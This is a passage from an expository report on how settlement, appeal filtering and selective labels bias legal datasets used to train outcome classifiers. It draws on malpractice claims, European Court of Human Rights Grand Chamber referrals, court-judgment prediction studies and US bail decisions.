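| Litigated | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

"Partly guilty" means guilty of a lesser offence or of only some of the charges. Defendants who settled were guilty as charged more than twice as often as those who fought the case. (The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee gives these two percentages the wrong way round.)

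The medieval rolls contain no verdict for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled. If all 68 defendants were innocent, the guilty share among settled cases would fall to 38%, and the difference would disappear. Klerman finds this implausible because clerks did record innocent verdicts in dropped cases. He suspects that judges often didn't ask for a verdict once they knew they could fine the defendant for settling.

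Jurors might also have treated the settlement itself as a sign of guilt. Klerman answers that this would be rational only if guilty defendants settled more often, and that it could not explain why partial verdicts were more common in litigated cases. Neither answer is conclusive. Jurors may have wrongly believed that guilty defendants settled more often, and they may have found defendants who had settled guilty of the full charge when they would have found others only partly guilty. A better reply is that historians expect the opposite bias, because medieval jurors often acquitted people when they thought royal justice too strict, and most people thought it too strict to try a man after he had made peace with his accuser.

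The theft cases show how misleading trial verdicts can be on their own. Juries convicted in 56% of litigated thefts, but 75% of defendants in the settled thefts were guilty. Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that prosecutors did slightly better than the 50% prediction and that any selection had favoured them.

Both studies suggest that trials under-represent violations, but neither shows why. Defendants in both settings had more at stake than their opponents, since doctors risk their reputations and convicted medieval defendants paid fines that went to the king, not the prosecutor. Defendants may also have known more about what happened. Either difference would lead them to settle the cases they would probably lose.

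In New York, by contrast, judgments and settlements were similar on average. Since 1957, courts there have required lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report how each case ended and who got what, mainly to stop them from overcharging. The reports are confidential, but a judge gave researchers access. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed 292,689 of them, from 2004 to 2013. Plaintiffs won 29% of the 3,849 cases that a court decided. The average judgment, counting defeats as zero, was $92,534, and the average settlement was $89,168. The distributions of judgments and settlements also look alike once each judgment is scaled down by the 29% chance of winning.

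Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, suggest that selection effects "may be small or nonexistent". They constructed the only known model without a selection effect. In it, the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, each misjudges the damages by a random percentage, and trial costs rise in proportion to the damages. A $10,000 claim is therefore exactly as likely to reach trial as a $1 million claim.

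This evidence concerns what cases are worth, but training a classifier of verdicts requires evidence about who would win. A $300,000 claim with a 30% chance of success and a $150,000 claim with a 60% chance are both worth $90,000 on average. If courts heard mostly claims of the first kind while the second kind settled, average payouts could match even though plaintiffs in the settled group would have won twice as often at trial. The researchers show that generalised screening, signalling and Priest–Klein models can all fit the New York figures. They prefer the model without selection because it needs fewer assumptions. Leandra Lederman's study of the US Tax Court, which Klerman and Lee also review, found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial, so the result about value may not hold elsewhere. The malpractice and medieval studies are better evidence for predicting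 liability.

### How many cases settle

The more cases settle, the less accurately trials may reflect all disputes. American lawyers often say that 95% of cases settle. Like Priest and Klein's 99%, this figure counts every case without a trial as a settlement. Helland and colleagues suggest that the 95% figure may come from a misreading of H. Laurence Ross's study of car insurance claims. In that study, 4% of claims went to trial, 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment, and the other 64% settled.

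*What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) examined about 3,300 federal cases from one district in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. The settlement rate was 57.7% in one district and 71.6% in the other, in line with the current estimate of about two thirds for the United States. Judges disposed of about 13% of the federal cases on motions before trial. The settlement rates may be too high, because court dockets often record only a "voluntary dismissal", which can mean that the parties settled or that the plaintiff gave up.

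The settlement rate depends heavily on the type of case and on which cases are counted. In the New York data, 84% of cases settled, clients abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%. Leaving out the abandoned cases raises the settlement rate to 98.5%. Nearly half of the New York cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit, so a dataset built from court filings would miss them.

Suppose a court decides every case that does not settle, and plaintiffs win 40% of the decisions. If 20% of cases settle (outside the United States, the rate is often no higher), plaintiffs would have won between 32% of all cases, if they would have lost every settled case, and 52%, if they would have won them all. If two thirds settle, the range is 13% to 80%. At New York's settlement rate of 98.5%, it is about 1% to 99%. Training data made up of judgments from a country where few people settle is therefore a much safer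 guide to filed lawsuits in general, however the parties bargained, but it is no better a guide to disputes that nobody took to court.

### Trial rates and win rates

Some researchers have tested the fifty-percent prediction without data on settled cases, by comparing groups of cases that go to trial at different rates. If the prediction is right, win rates should be close to 50% in groups where trials are rare, but could be far from 50% where trials are common.

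Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found this pattern across types of case and across judges. As Klerman and Lee describe the results, plaintiffs' win rates were very close to 50% where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and varied widely where trials were frequent. Waldfogel fitted the model to the data on judges and inferred that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, and defendants in tort cases. Daniel Kessler and colleagues later found that plaintiffs' win rates were 3.8% lower where the defendant had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

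These tests all used American data, but the model is meant to describe bargaining in any legal system. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, therefore tested it in Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of cases settle, many people have no lawyer, and neither side can demand broad access to the other's evidence before trial. In about half a million observations, win rates again moved towards 50% as trials became rarer. They also tested and rejected the hypothesis that unequal information pushes win rates away from 50% as trials become rare. They regard their findings as strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

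A coincidence is less likely because the two countries have such different courts. But a match between trial rates and win rates cannot establish that the Priest–Klein model is right. Gelbach has shown that a generalised version of the model can produce nearly any combination of the two rates, and Helland and colleagues extend the point to screening and signalling models. Someone correcting a classifier would also need to know how the settled cases would have come out, which neither Waldfogel nor Chang and Hubbard could observe.

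### What a win rate reveals about the law

Priest and Klein's hypothesis that the law cannot be inferred from win rates assumes that the parties adjust to any legal change. If a court became more favourable to plaintiffs, different cases would settle, and plaintiffs would still win about half of the trials.

Klerman and Lee know of only one study that tests this directly. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue (1995) reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession struggle to find new ones and are therefore more likely to sue for discrimination, even on weak grounds. If settlements removed all the additional weak cases, the win rate at trial would stay the same. The win rate fell during recessions, so settlements must not have removed them all. The study tests a change in the quality of cases rather than in the law, but the logic is the same.

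Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, generalise this into a defence of win rates as evidence, arguing that selection shrinks the effect of a legal change without erasing it. In the Priest–Klein figures computed earlier, lowering the decision standard from one standard deviation above the average dispute to the average would raise the share of all disputes that plaintiffs would win from 16% to 50%, or 34 points. With fairly inaccurate parties (σ at half the spread of disputes), the win rate at trial rises from 31% to 50%, or 19 points. With very accurate parties (σ at 0.05), it rises by only 2 points. The trial win rate moves in the right direction in both cases, provided that people do not change their conduct in response to the new standard.

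Gelbach calls this position "unduly optimistic". Klerman and Lee prove that win rates move in the right direction under certain conditions, but Gelbach argues that nobody can easily tell whether those conditions hold. Models that satisfy the conditions look much like models that do not, so assuming that they hold is little different from assuming that selection is harmless.

Extending the earlier screening example shows what can go wrong. As before, only the defendant knows how strong the claim is, damages are $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. Plaintiffs would win 20% of weak claims, 50% of middling ones and 80% of strong ones.

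| | Before the change in the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, middling and strong claims | 50%, 20%, 30% | 10%, 60%, 30% |
| Plaintiff's best demand | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Claims that go to trial | Weak and middling | Weak only |
| Plaintiffs' win rate if every claim were tried | 44% | 56% |
| Plaintiffs' win rate at trial | 29% | 20% |

The change in the law turns most of the weak claims into middling ones. Because there are now so many middling claims, plaintiffs do better with a demand that defendants facing such claims will accept. Only the remaining weak claims go to trial, so plaintiffs win fewer trials even though the law has moved in their favour.

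Examples like this one prove only that a reversal is possible. Klerman and Lee's position is a reasonable default where something is known about how the parties bargain, and the recession study supports it for one kind of lawsuit. Gelbach is right that the verdicts alone cannot justify it. The problem also arises in practice. Lahav and Siegelman, in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (2019), examined a steep fall in plaintiffs' win rate in the US federal courts. A changing mix of cases could account for about 60% of the fall. The rest was 14 percentage points over ten years, and the most obvious explanations did not fit the data. A classifier given the year of each judgment would learn the whole fall as a change in how courts judged the same conduct.

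### Correcting a classifier trained on malpractice verdicts

The malpractice study, unlike most collections of verdicts, has the numbers needed to calculate how far off a classifier would be. Suppose 1,000 claims match the same description and half involve error. At the trial rates Studdert and colleagues found, 50 of the 500 claims with error (10%) and 115 of the 500 without (23%) would reach a verdict. Error claims would then make up about 30% of the 165 tried claims. Even if every verdict were correct, a classifier trained on them would put the chance of error at about 30%, when it is 50%.

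The same calculation works for any other starting share. If e is the share of error among all claims with a given description and t is the share among those that reach a verdict, then

t/(1 − t) = (10/23) · e/(1 − e).

A true share of 20% becomes 10% in the record, and a true share of 80% becomes 63%.

Verdicts lower the classifier's estimate further, to 19%. Payment followed 43% of verdicts in error claims and 9% in the others, so about 32 of the 165 tried claims would be labeled "violation". *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. Not all of the drop from verdicts is label noise, because juries decide whether the doctor was negligent, and a medical error is not always negligence. But if the aim is to predict error, selection lowers the estimate from 50% to 30%, and verdicts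 lower it to 19%.

Someone who knows all four rates can undo both steps, starting with the verdicts. If r is the share of tried claims that led to payment, then

t = (r − 0.09)/(0.43 − 0.09),

which turns 19% back into about 30%. Multiplying the odds of error by 2.3 then gives about 50%. The order matters. If the modeller skips the first step and simply reweights the tried claims, counting each paid one as 10 claims and each unpaid one as 4.35, the estimate comes to only 36%, because many of the unpaid claims did involve error.

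This correction assumes the four rates are the same for every description the classifier might receive. If claims of error in childbirth go to trial more often than claims of error in surgery, for example, an average rate will overcorrect one group and undercorrect the other. There is also no reason to expect the factor of 2.3 to apply to another country or another kind of lawsuit.

An insurer could avoid much of the problem by training on all its closed claims and using payment as the label. Claimants were paid in 57% of the 1,404 claims, close to the 63% that involved error, but in only 24% of those that reached a verdict. Payment was about as reliable a label out of court as at trial, matching the physician reviewers' judgment in 73% of claims without a verdict and 70% of those with one. Both figures may be too high because the reviewers knew the outcomes. Payments out of court also reflect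 the parties' decision rather than a court's, and a small payment may only mean that the insurer wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

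## Appealed judgments at the European Court of Human Rights

When a higher court can overturn a lower court's ruling, most losing parties never learn how the higher court would have decided their case. Someone who wants to predict the higher court's decisions can train a model on the few cases it decided, which are unlikely to be typical, or on the lower court's many cases, some of which would have ended differently on appeal. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a well-studied example.

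### How a case reaches the Grand Chamber

The Court hears complaints that a member state of the Council of Europe has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance by denying somebody a fair trial. A Chamber of seven judges decides most of the cases that researchers use, by majority vote. The Grand Chamber is above it and has 17 judges. No application goes there directly, as the Court explains on its page *Grand Chamber*. A Chamber can hand over a case before ruling on it if the case raises a serious question of interpretation or if its ruling might contradict an earlier decision. Otherwise, either side can request a referral within three months of the Chamber's judgment, and a panel of five judges decides whether to allow it.

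*The Five-Judge Panel of the Grand Chamber* (2025), written in a personal capacity by Frédéric Krenc, a judge at the Court, describes the panel that decides whether to refer a Chamber's judgment to the Grand Chamber. The panel must accept a request that raises a serious question about the interpretation or application of the Convention, or a serious issue of general importance. It accepts about 5% of requests. It referred six cases in 2023 and three in 2024, and on 15 June 2026 it rejected all six requests before it, according to the Court's notice *Referral requests* (2026). It gives no reasons and keeps its votes secret. Krenc says that the panel may also consider whether another pending case would suit the question better, whether Chambers should develop the law further first and, in case of doubt, how busy the Grand Chamber is. Panel members sometimes prefer not to refer a ruling they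 disagree with, because the procedure exists to shape the case law rather than to give every case a second hearing.

A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the Grand Chamber would have agreed with the Chamber. A Chamber judgment that nobody refers becomes final and binds the state, so its label is correct for anyone who wants to know what the state must do. But if a model should predict the Grand Chamber's rulings, the label is indeterminate, because nobody knows how the 17 judges would have ruled. Steging and Zbiegień took the second view in a 2025 experiment on how much the treatment of these labels matters.

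### Nine ways to label a Chamber judgment

The experiment used 5,902 Chamber judgments and 191 Grand Chamber judgments from 1968 to 2023 on Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial. The model was trained on judgments from before 2015 and tested on later ones.

| | Training cases | Violations | Test cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | 5,031 | 87% | 871 | 70% |
| Grand Chamber | 157 | 63% | 34 | 47% |

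The model was a Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. It received the part of each judgment that sets out the facts and returned a probability of violation. Because violations were so common, Steging and Zbiegień trained it on balanced sets, where half of the cases were violations. They used seven such sets for each level of the Court, and the results below are averages over the seven.

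Balancing selects cases by their label, but at rates the researchers know. In the original training data, Chambers found about seven violations for every non-violation. A predicted 50% chance of a violation from a model trained on a balanced set of Chamber cases therefore corresponds to about 87% in the original mix. The predictions are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure an applicant's actual chances.

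Suppose a Chamber votes 5–2 that there was a violation. The nine methods treat that case as follows.

| Method | Treatment of the 5–2 case | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber ruling | Labels it "violation" | The Grand Chamber would have agreed |
| Grand Chamber only | Drops it | Whether a case reaches the Grand Chamber is unrelated to its outcome |
| Grand Chamber only, reweighted | Drops it, but gives more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble Chamber cases | Every case had some chance of getting there, and no unrecorded factor affects both that chance and the outcome |
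| Nearest neighbour | Copies the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Cases with similar texts would get the same ruling |
| All votes | Enters it seven times, five as "violation" and two as "no violation", with a weight of 1/7 each | All the judges' views are equally valid, even when they conflict |
| Average vote | Labels it 5/7, or 0.71 | An average of the votes is meaningful |
| Any vote for | Labels it "violation" | A judge who finds a violation is right |
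| Any vote against | Labels it "no violation" | A judge who finds no violation is right |
| Unanimous only | Drops it | Unanimous Chambers are right |

Most research on judgment prediction uses the first method, usually without mentioning the assumption. The first method and the last five differ only in how they treat split decisions, so they would all have produced the same label if the vote had been 7–0.

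The case data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, and the referral procedure makes some of them doubtful. Reweighting, whose mathematics a later section covers, requires that every case could have reached the Grand Chamber, which Steging and Zbiegień acknowledge is false in practice. It also requires the modeller to know every reason for referral that is related to the outcome, but the panel does not publish its reasons. Some of these reasons, such as the Grand Chamber's workload, are harmless because they have no bearing on whether a trial was fair. But a panel member's suspicion that the Chamber made a mistake may well be related to the outcome.

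### What 34 test cases can show

Steging and Zbiegień scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely yes-or-no predictions track the actual rulings:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN count the violations and non-violations that the model predicts correctly. FP counts the non-violations it labels as violations, and FN counts the violations it labels as non-violations. The MCC is 1 for a perfect model, about 0 for a model that guesses, and −1 for a model that is always wrong. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always predicted "violation" would be right in 70% of the later Chamber cases. Its MCC would be 0 by convention.

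The next table gives average scores multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation across the seven training sets in brackets.

| Method | 34 Grand Chamber cases | 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber ruling | −4.7 (6.1) | 14.4 (2.6) |
| Grand Chamber only | 18.7 (20.0) | 0.1 (3.0) |
| Grand Chamber only, reweighted | 23.1 (17.4) | 1.2 (6.8) |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.5 (11.0) | 9.1 (6.6) |
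| All votes | −5.9 (14.7) | 16.2 (4.4) |
| Average vote | 1.9 (17.3) | 14.5 (3.9) |
| Any vote for | 1.4 (19.2) | 11.6 (5.5) |
| Any vote against | 3.9 (16.6) | 14.4 (3.1) |
| Unanimous only | 1.3 (13.4) | 15.2 (3.7) |

Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases did best on Grand Chamber cases and no better than guessing on Chamber cases. The other models did the reverse. This may not mean that the two levels apply the Convention differently, or even that a model trained by the standard method learns nothing about the Grand Chamber.

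The Grand Chamber test, with 16 violations and 18 non-violations, is too small to support either conclusion. A model that got 21 of the 34 cases right would score about 24, close to the best result in the table, and one that got 16 right would score about −6, close to the standard method's result, so the two results differ by about five cases. A single model guessing at random would score between −34 and 34 in 95% of such tests. Averaging over seven models reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having only 34 cases.

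Comparing the "all votes" and "average vote" methods also gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. Their scores on the Grand Chamber cases are almost eight points apart, even though under the usual training objective (cross-entropy loss), seven weighted copies of a case and one copy labelled 5/7 pull the model towards exactly the same prediction.

The 34 cases are enough to show that none of the nine methods predicts the Grand Chamber well, since a good predictor would almost certainly have scored far above 23, but they are too few to rank the methods. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many cases, which the Grand Chamber would need about 36 years to decide at its 2015 to 2023 rate. The Chamber test is much larger, and scores of 9 to 16 there are too high to be luck, but they measure agreement with labels that count as indeterminate in the experiment.

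Differences in text length and sample size may also contribute to the pattern. The Longformer reads at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). That was enough for 85% of the Chamber cases in the training data but only 46% of the Grand Chamber cases, and the researchers cut the middle out of the longer ones. Each balanced set of Grand Chamber cases had 116 examples, compared with 1,376 for Chambers.

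The experiment gives better evidence that the choice of method can change individual predictions. In one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 with the "any vote for" method and 0.02 with "unanimous only". In another, the reweighted method and "unanimous only" were also 0.91 apart. One of the two cases had a single dissent, and Steging and Zbiegień found nothing in either that would explain the difference. Part of the first gap probably arises because "any vote for" turns some non-violations into violations, which generally pushes predictions towards 1. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such gaps are. But a lawyer given either number could not tell how much it depended on an assumption about split votes.

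### Why the Grand Chamber finds fewer violations

The Grand Chamber's violation rate was 24 percentage points lower than the Chambers' in the training years and 23 points lower in the test years. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with few Grand Chamber cases.

One possible reason is that the Grand Chamber gets the close cases. In the Priest–Klein model, close disputes produce win rates near 50%, and the Grand Chamber's rates of 63% and 47% would fit. But in that model the parties filter cases by settling, whereas here a panel of judges does most of the filtering, and it looks for new or important questions rather than close ones. Such questions are often close too, since the answer is hard to predict when no earlier judgment has given one. But according to Krenc, the panel sometimes refers a case to end a conflict in the case law or to consolidate a recent development, and the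 answer may then be fairly clear. Chambers, meanwhile, have dealt with many near-identical complaints under Article 6, such as complaints about trials that dragged on for years, and states usually lose these.

The Grand Chamber might also be more lenient towards states. If it had received a random sample of the Chambers' cases, it would have had to reverse 28% of their findings of violation to bring the rate down from 87% to 63%. Comparing the two rulings in referred cases would show how often the levels disagree there, but not how often they would disagree in the cases that the panel turned away. The difference between routine and novel cases probably accounts for most of the gap, because the referral criteria are designed to produce that difference, but the violation rates alone cannot confirm this.

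The reason matters for training a model, as a simulation of the US Supreme Court shows. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008) contrasts the justices' high reversal rate with that of the federal appeals courts, which hear many routine cases and reversed only about 30% of rulings in the twentieth century.

Kastellec and Lax used simulations to test how the Supreme Court's choice of cases affects a predictor. They took appeals court decisions on police searches and assigned a weight to each relevant fact, such as whether the police had a warrant or searched a home. They treated these weights as the Court's true preferences and used them to calculate the probability that it would uphold each search, then drew the outcome at random using that probability. In each simulation, the Court heard 300 cases, 180 chosen at random and 120 by a selection rule. The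 researchers fitted a statistical model to those cases and used it to predict the outcomes of all the others. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each rule.

Trained on 300 random cases, the model typically got 19% of the other cases wrong. When the Court favoured close cases, where the probability of a ruling for the police was between 45% and 55%, the model got 18% wrong, even though the sample overstated the share of rulings against the police by 11 points (the true share was about 25%). When the Court favoured cases that looked like clear wins for the police but that the police lost, the model got 53% wrong. Always predicting a win for the police would have been wrong in only 25% of cases. In a sample that favoured surprising outcomes in both directions, the model estimated that searching a home raised the chance of a ruling for the police by 3.5 points, when it actually lowered that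 chance by about 40 points.

Favouring close cases is ignorable selection because closeness depends only on facts the model receives, whereas whether an outcome is surprising depends on the ruling itself. The simulation gives the model every fact that the Court weighs, so in this respect the task is easier than in reality.

If the Strasbourg panel mostly refers cases that look close on their facts, a model trained on Grand Chamber rulings will get the violation rate wrong but lose little else. If the panel refers cases because of an unusual feature that the Chamber overlooked and the written facts barely mention, the model will learn to treat the outcomes of exceptional cases as typical. Both are consistent with Krenc's account, and because the panel does not publish its reasons, an outsider cannot tell how common each is.

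Other courts filter their cases differently, so the success rate at one is a poor guide to the rate at another. France's Court of Cassation has much less freedom than the US Supreme Court to choose its cases. It rejected the appeal in 67.5% of its civil rulings from 2016 to 2025, according to *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026). Sometimes the filter removes one kind of case completely. *ImmigrationReason* (2026) is a dataset of 12,375 US immigration appeals for testing language models. Its documentation warns that it covers only petitions that were denied and then appealed. A model trained on it would therefore have no examples of petitions that the first official approved.

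### Facts written after the ruling

Research on predicting Strasbourg judgments from their text goes back to a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues. *DRAssist* (2025) reports that a later model by Masha Medvedeva and colleagues, which counted short sequences of words, was right 75% of the time on average. These studies used the Court's own judgments. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) summarises a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. The vast majority did not attempt real prediction, and the few that did were much less accurate.

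Judgments of all kinds, including criminal convictions, tend to set out the facts that support the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps a model predict the outcomes of 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The model predicted whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way from a short summary of the facts, which a language model had extracted under instructions to leave out the outcome. The model could use 5,000 three-word phrases, and the researchers had a language model pick out 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

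| Phrases available to the model | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in the test | 60.9 |
| All except the 200, in both training and test | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 | 56.1 |

The 200 phrases were nearly enough on their own, but a model that never saw them did almost as well. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments written after the fact are contaminated but still usable if researchers audit them, which is probably too optimistic. When two legal reviewers checked a sample of the phrases, the language model's classifications matched one reviewer's 67% of the time and the other's 53%, so many phrases that reveal the outcome may have remained. Some of the 200 may not reveal the outcome at all. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" could simply come from the name of a common type of wage claim. Deleting phrases also cannot restore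 facts that the judge left out because they supported the opposite outcome.

Documents from before the ruling avoid the problem but are rarely available. Medvedeva and colleagues obtained some for Strasbourg in 2021, and their models did worse with them than with judgments. Watson and colleagues point out that performance may have dropped both because the early documents contain fewer hints of the court's decision and because they contain less relevant information. American civil cases allow a related comparison, because at some stages the facts come from the plaintiff's complaint and at others from the judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested how well the tone of the text alone reveals the winner, measured by the probability that a model ranks a winning case above a losing one (0.5 is guessing). This probability reached 0.72 for findings that judges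 wrote after trial but was no more than 0.57 for complaints. Plaintiffs argue their own side in a complaint whether or not they go on to win, so its tone reveals little about the outcome.

Even with the facts in the Court's own words, a recent language model did little better than a guess of "violation" in every case. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. It predicted 77% to 82% of the rulings correctly, depending on the instructions. Always guessing "violation" would have been right in 77%, so the best result was better by one case. The sample is too small to show much about the model's ability.

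The written facts of a case can also omit the information that decided a point. In one case, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 produced an argument under one set of instructions that the restriction was probably unlawful. The Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because neither side disputed this. Raina and colleagues note that this information was in the parties' submissions, which the model never received.

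### Applications that never reach a judgment

Most applications to the Court end without a judgment, because the Court declares them inadmissible or strikes them out. An application can be inadmissible because the applicant did not first try the national courts, for example, or because the complaint is "manifestly ill-founded". Complaints rejected on the second ground are the weakest on their merits, and they end in a decision on admissibility instead of a judgment of "no violation". A dataset of judgments therefore leaves out the clearest examples of lawful conduct.

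Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications reach a judgment and the Court finds a violation in 87 of them. If none of the other 900 involved a violation, the rate among all applications would be 8.7% rather than 87%. The true rate would be higher, since some people whose rights a state violated fail on procedural grounds. Labelling every inadmissible application "no violation" would therefore add label noise. It would be better to add only the manifestly ill-founded complaints, because the Court did look at their merits. Even those labels would lack the Grand Chamber's authority because, as Krenc explains, nobody can refer a complaint to it once a Chamber has declared that complaint inadmissible.

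Changes in how the Court distributes its work also affect the record. Since 2010, three-judge Committees have been able to decide cases covered by well-established case law, and nobody can refer their judgments either. If many routine violations moved from Chambers to Committees, that could explain part of the fall in the Chambers' violation rate from 87% to 70%. As with the falling win rate in the US federal courts, a model could wrongly treat the fall as a change in how the Court judges the same conduct.

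Recent work with language models tends to acknowledge selection or limit it rather than correct for it. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests how fairly language models behave as judges, repeats its analysis without Chinese cases filed before 2014, because Chinese courts published their rulings much less consistently until then. Missing rulings can rarely be counted, but Slovakia has an official register that describes every criminal verdict from 2018 to 2022. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) compares the register with the published texts and cannot match 11% of the verdicts (13,931 cases). Researchers can use such a register to check whether the missing verdicts differ from the rest, but no comparable list exists of people who had a good complaint against a state and never applied to Strasbourg.

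## Bail decisions that hide the outcome

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Bail is release on a promise to come back to court, often backed by money. The judge has to estimate, among other things, how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing. If a released defendant misses one, the court records the absence. A jailed defendant can hardly miss one, because officers bring them to the courtroom, and the court then records an appearance just as if they had come voluntarily.

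Data have *selective labels* when an official's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome of interest. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). Medical researchers had long known of a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a study that confirms disease only in patients whom doctors chose for a definitive test can give a wrong estimate of diagnostic accuracy.

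Bail records should contain little label noise because they record an event rather than a verdict, as a judgment or a content removal does, and people rarely disagree about whether a defendant was in the courtroom. However, nobody can find out whether someone jailed in 2017 would have come to court, while a moderator can still rule on a post that nobody reported. The problem also depends on what the model should predict. A model of the judge's own verdict, release or detention, has a label for every defendant. Selective labels affect verdicts only where one official decides whether another will ever rule, as when a prosecutor drops a weak case and no court decides it.

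### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to test whether an algorithm would make better release decisions than judges. But the algorithm would release some people whom a judge jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The researchers' method, *contraction*, uses the fact that in many courts some judges are more lenient than others and cases go to judges more or less at random.

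Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each receive 500 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 400, of whom 50 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 250, of whom 20 fail to appear. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 400 released defendants and has the algorithm jail the 150 it rates as riskiest, which leaves 250 free. The record contains the outcomes of all 250. If only 12 of them failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

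Contraction needs no unseen outcomes because the algorithm only jails more of the defendants the lenient judge released. It works even if judges rely on facts missing from the file, because random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. But it tests the algorithm only as a second filter after the lenient judge. The comparison leaves out the 100 defendants that judge jailed, so it cannot show whether releasing any of them would have been a mistake.

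*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of judges to study bail in New York City. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both results involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done if released. The contraction method avoids such estimates.

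A randomised trial was less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) randomly varied whether a judge received a risk score's recommendations. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model made them less accurate. Both results may be right, because the New York simulation used a machine learning model built from many local cases, while the trial tested an existing risk score.

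### Five ways to label a jailed defendant

Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied bail using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear. Among those denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died.

Defendants can be jailed even when a judge grants bail, so the researchers treated a label as indeterminate whenever an intervention had probably produced it. This covers defendants who paid none or only part of their bail, 99.3% of whom appeared in court. It also covers bonds that the court terminated, for instance because it dismissed or transferred the case, and bail that a judge revoked for reasons other than a missed hearing. The label is determinate if the defendant posted bail, forfeited it by missing a hearing, or had it revoked for that reason.

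Two of these choices are debatable. Defendants with terminated bonds failed to appear 6.2% of the time, more often than the average defendant, so many of them must have been free for at least part of the time. The rule for revoked bail keeps defendants in the observed group only if they lost bail after missing a hearing, so whether a case counts as observed depends on its label. This non-ignorable selection raises the rate of non-appearance among the observed cases.

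Steging and Zbiegień trained logistic regression models and two types of model that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, with five ways of handling the indeterminate cases. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing and balanced the training sets so that half of the defendants had failed to appear. The last three columns give the average Matthews correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100, on test cases with determinate labels.

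| Method | Label for a jailed defendant | Assumption | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Usually "appeared" | The defendant would also have appeared if free | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Detention as failure | "Failed to appear" | The judge correctly expected non-appearance | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Observed only | None; the case drops out | Jailed defendants are a random sample of all defendants | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
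| Observed, reweighted | None, but similar released defendants count for more | Everyone had some chance of release, and the file holds every fact that affected it | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | Taken from the 52 most similar observed cases | Defendants with similar files behave alike | 10.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

All 15 scores lie between 9.8 and 11.5. They are low partly because non-appearance is rare. If 4% of defendants failed to appear, a model that correctly classified 65% of them and 65% of the others would score about 12. No method is consistently best. Keeping the labels as recorded gave the best random forest but nearly the worst XGBoost model.

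The predictions differed much more than the scores. Steging and Zbiegień measured how far they would have to shift one method's predictions to match the spread of another's, and found that changing the labelling method altered the predictions more than changing the type of model. The "observed only" and "observed, reweighted" methods were the only two that gave practically the same predictions.

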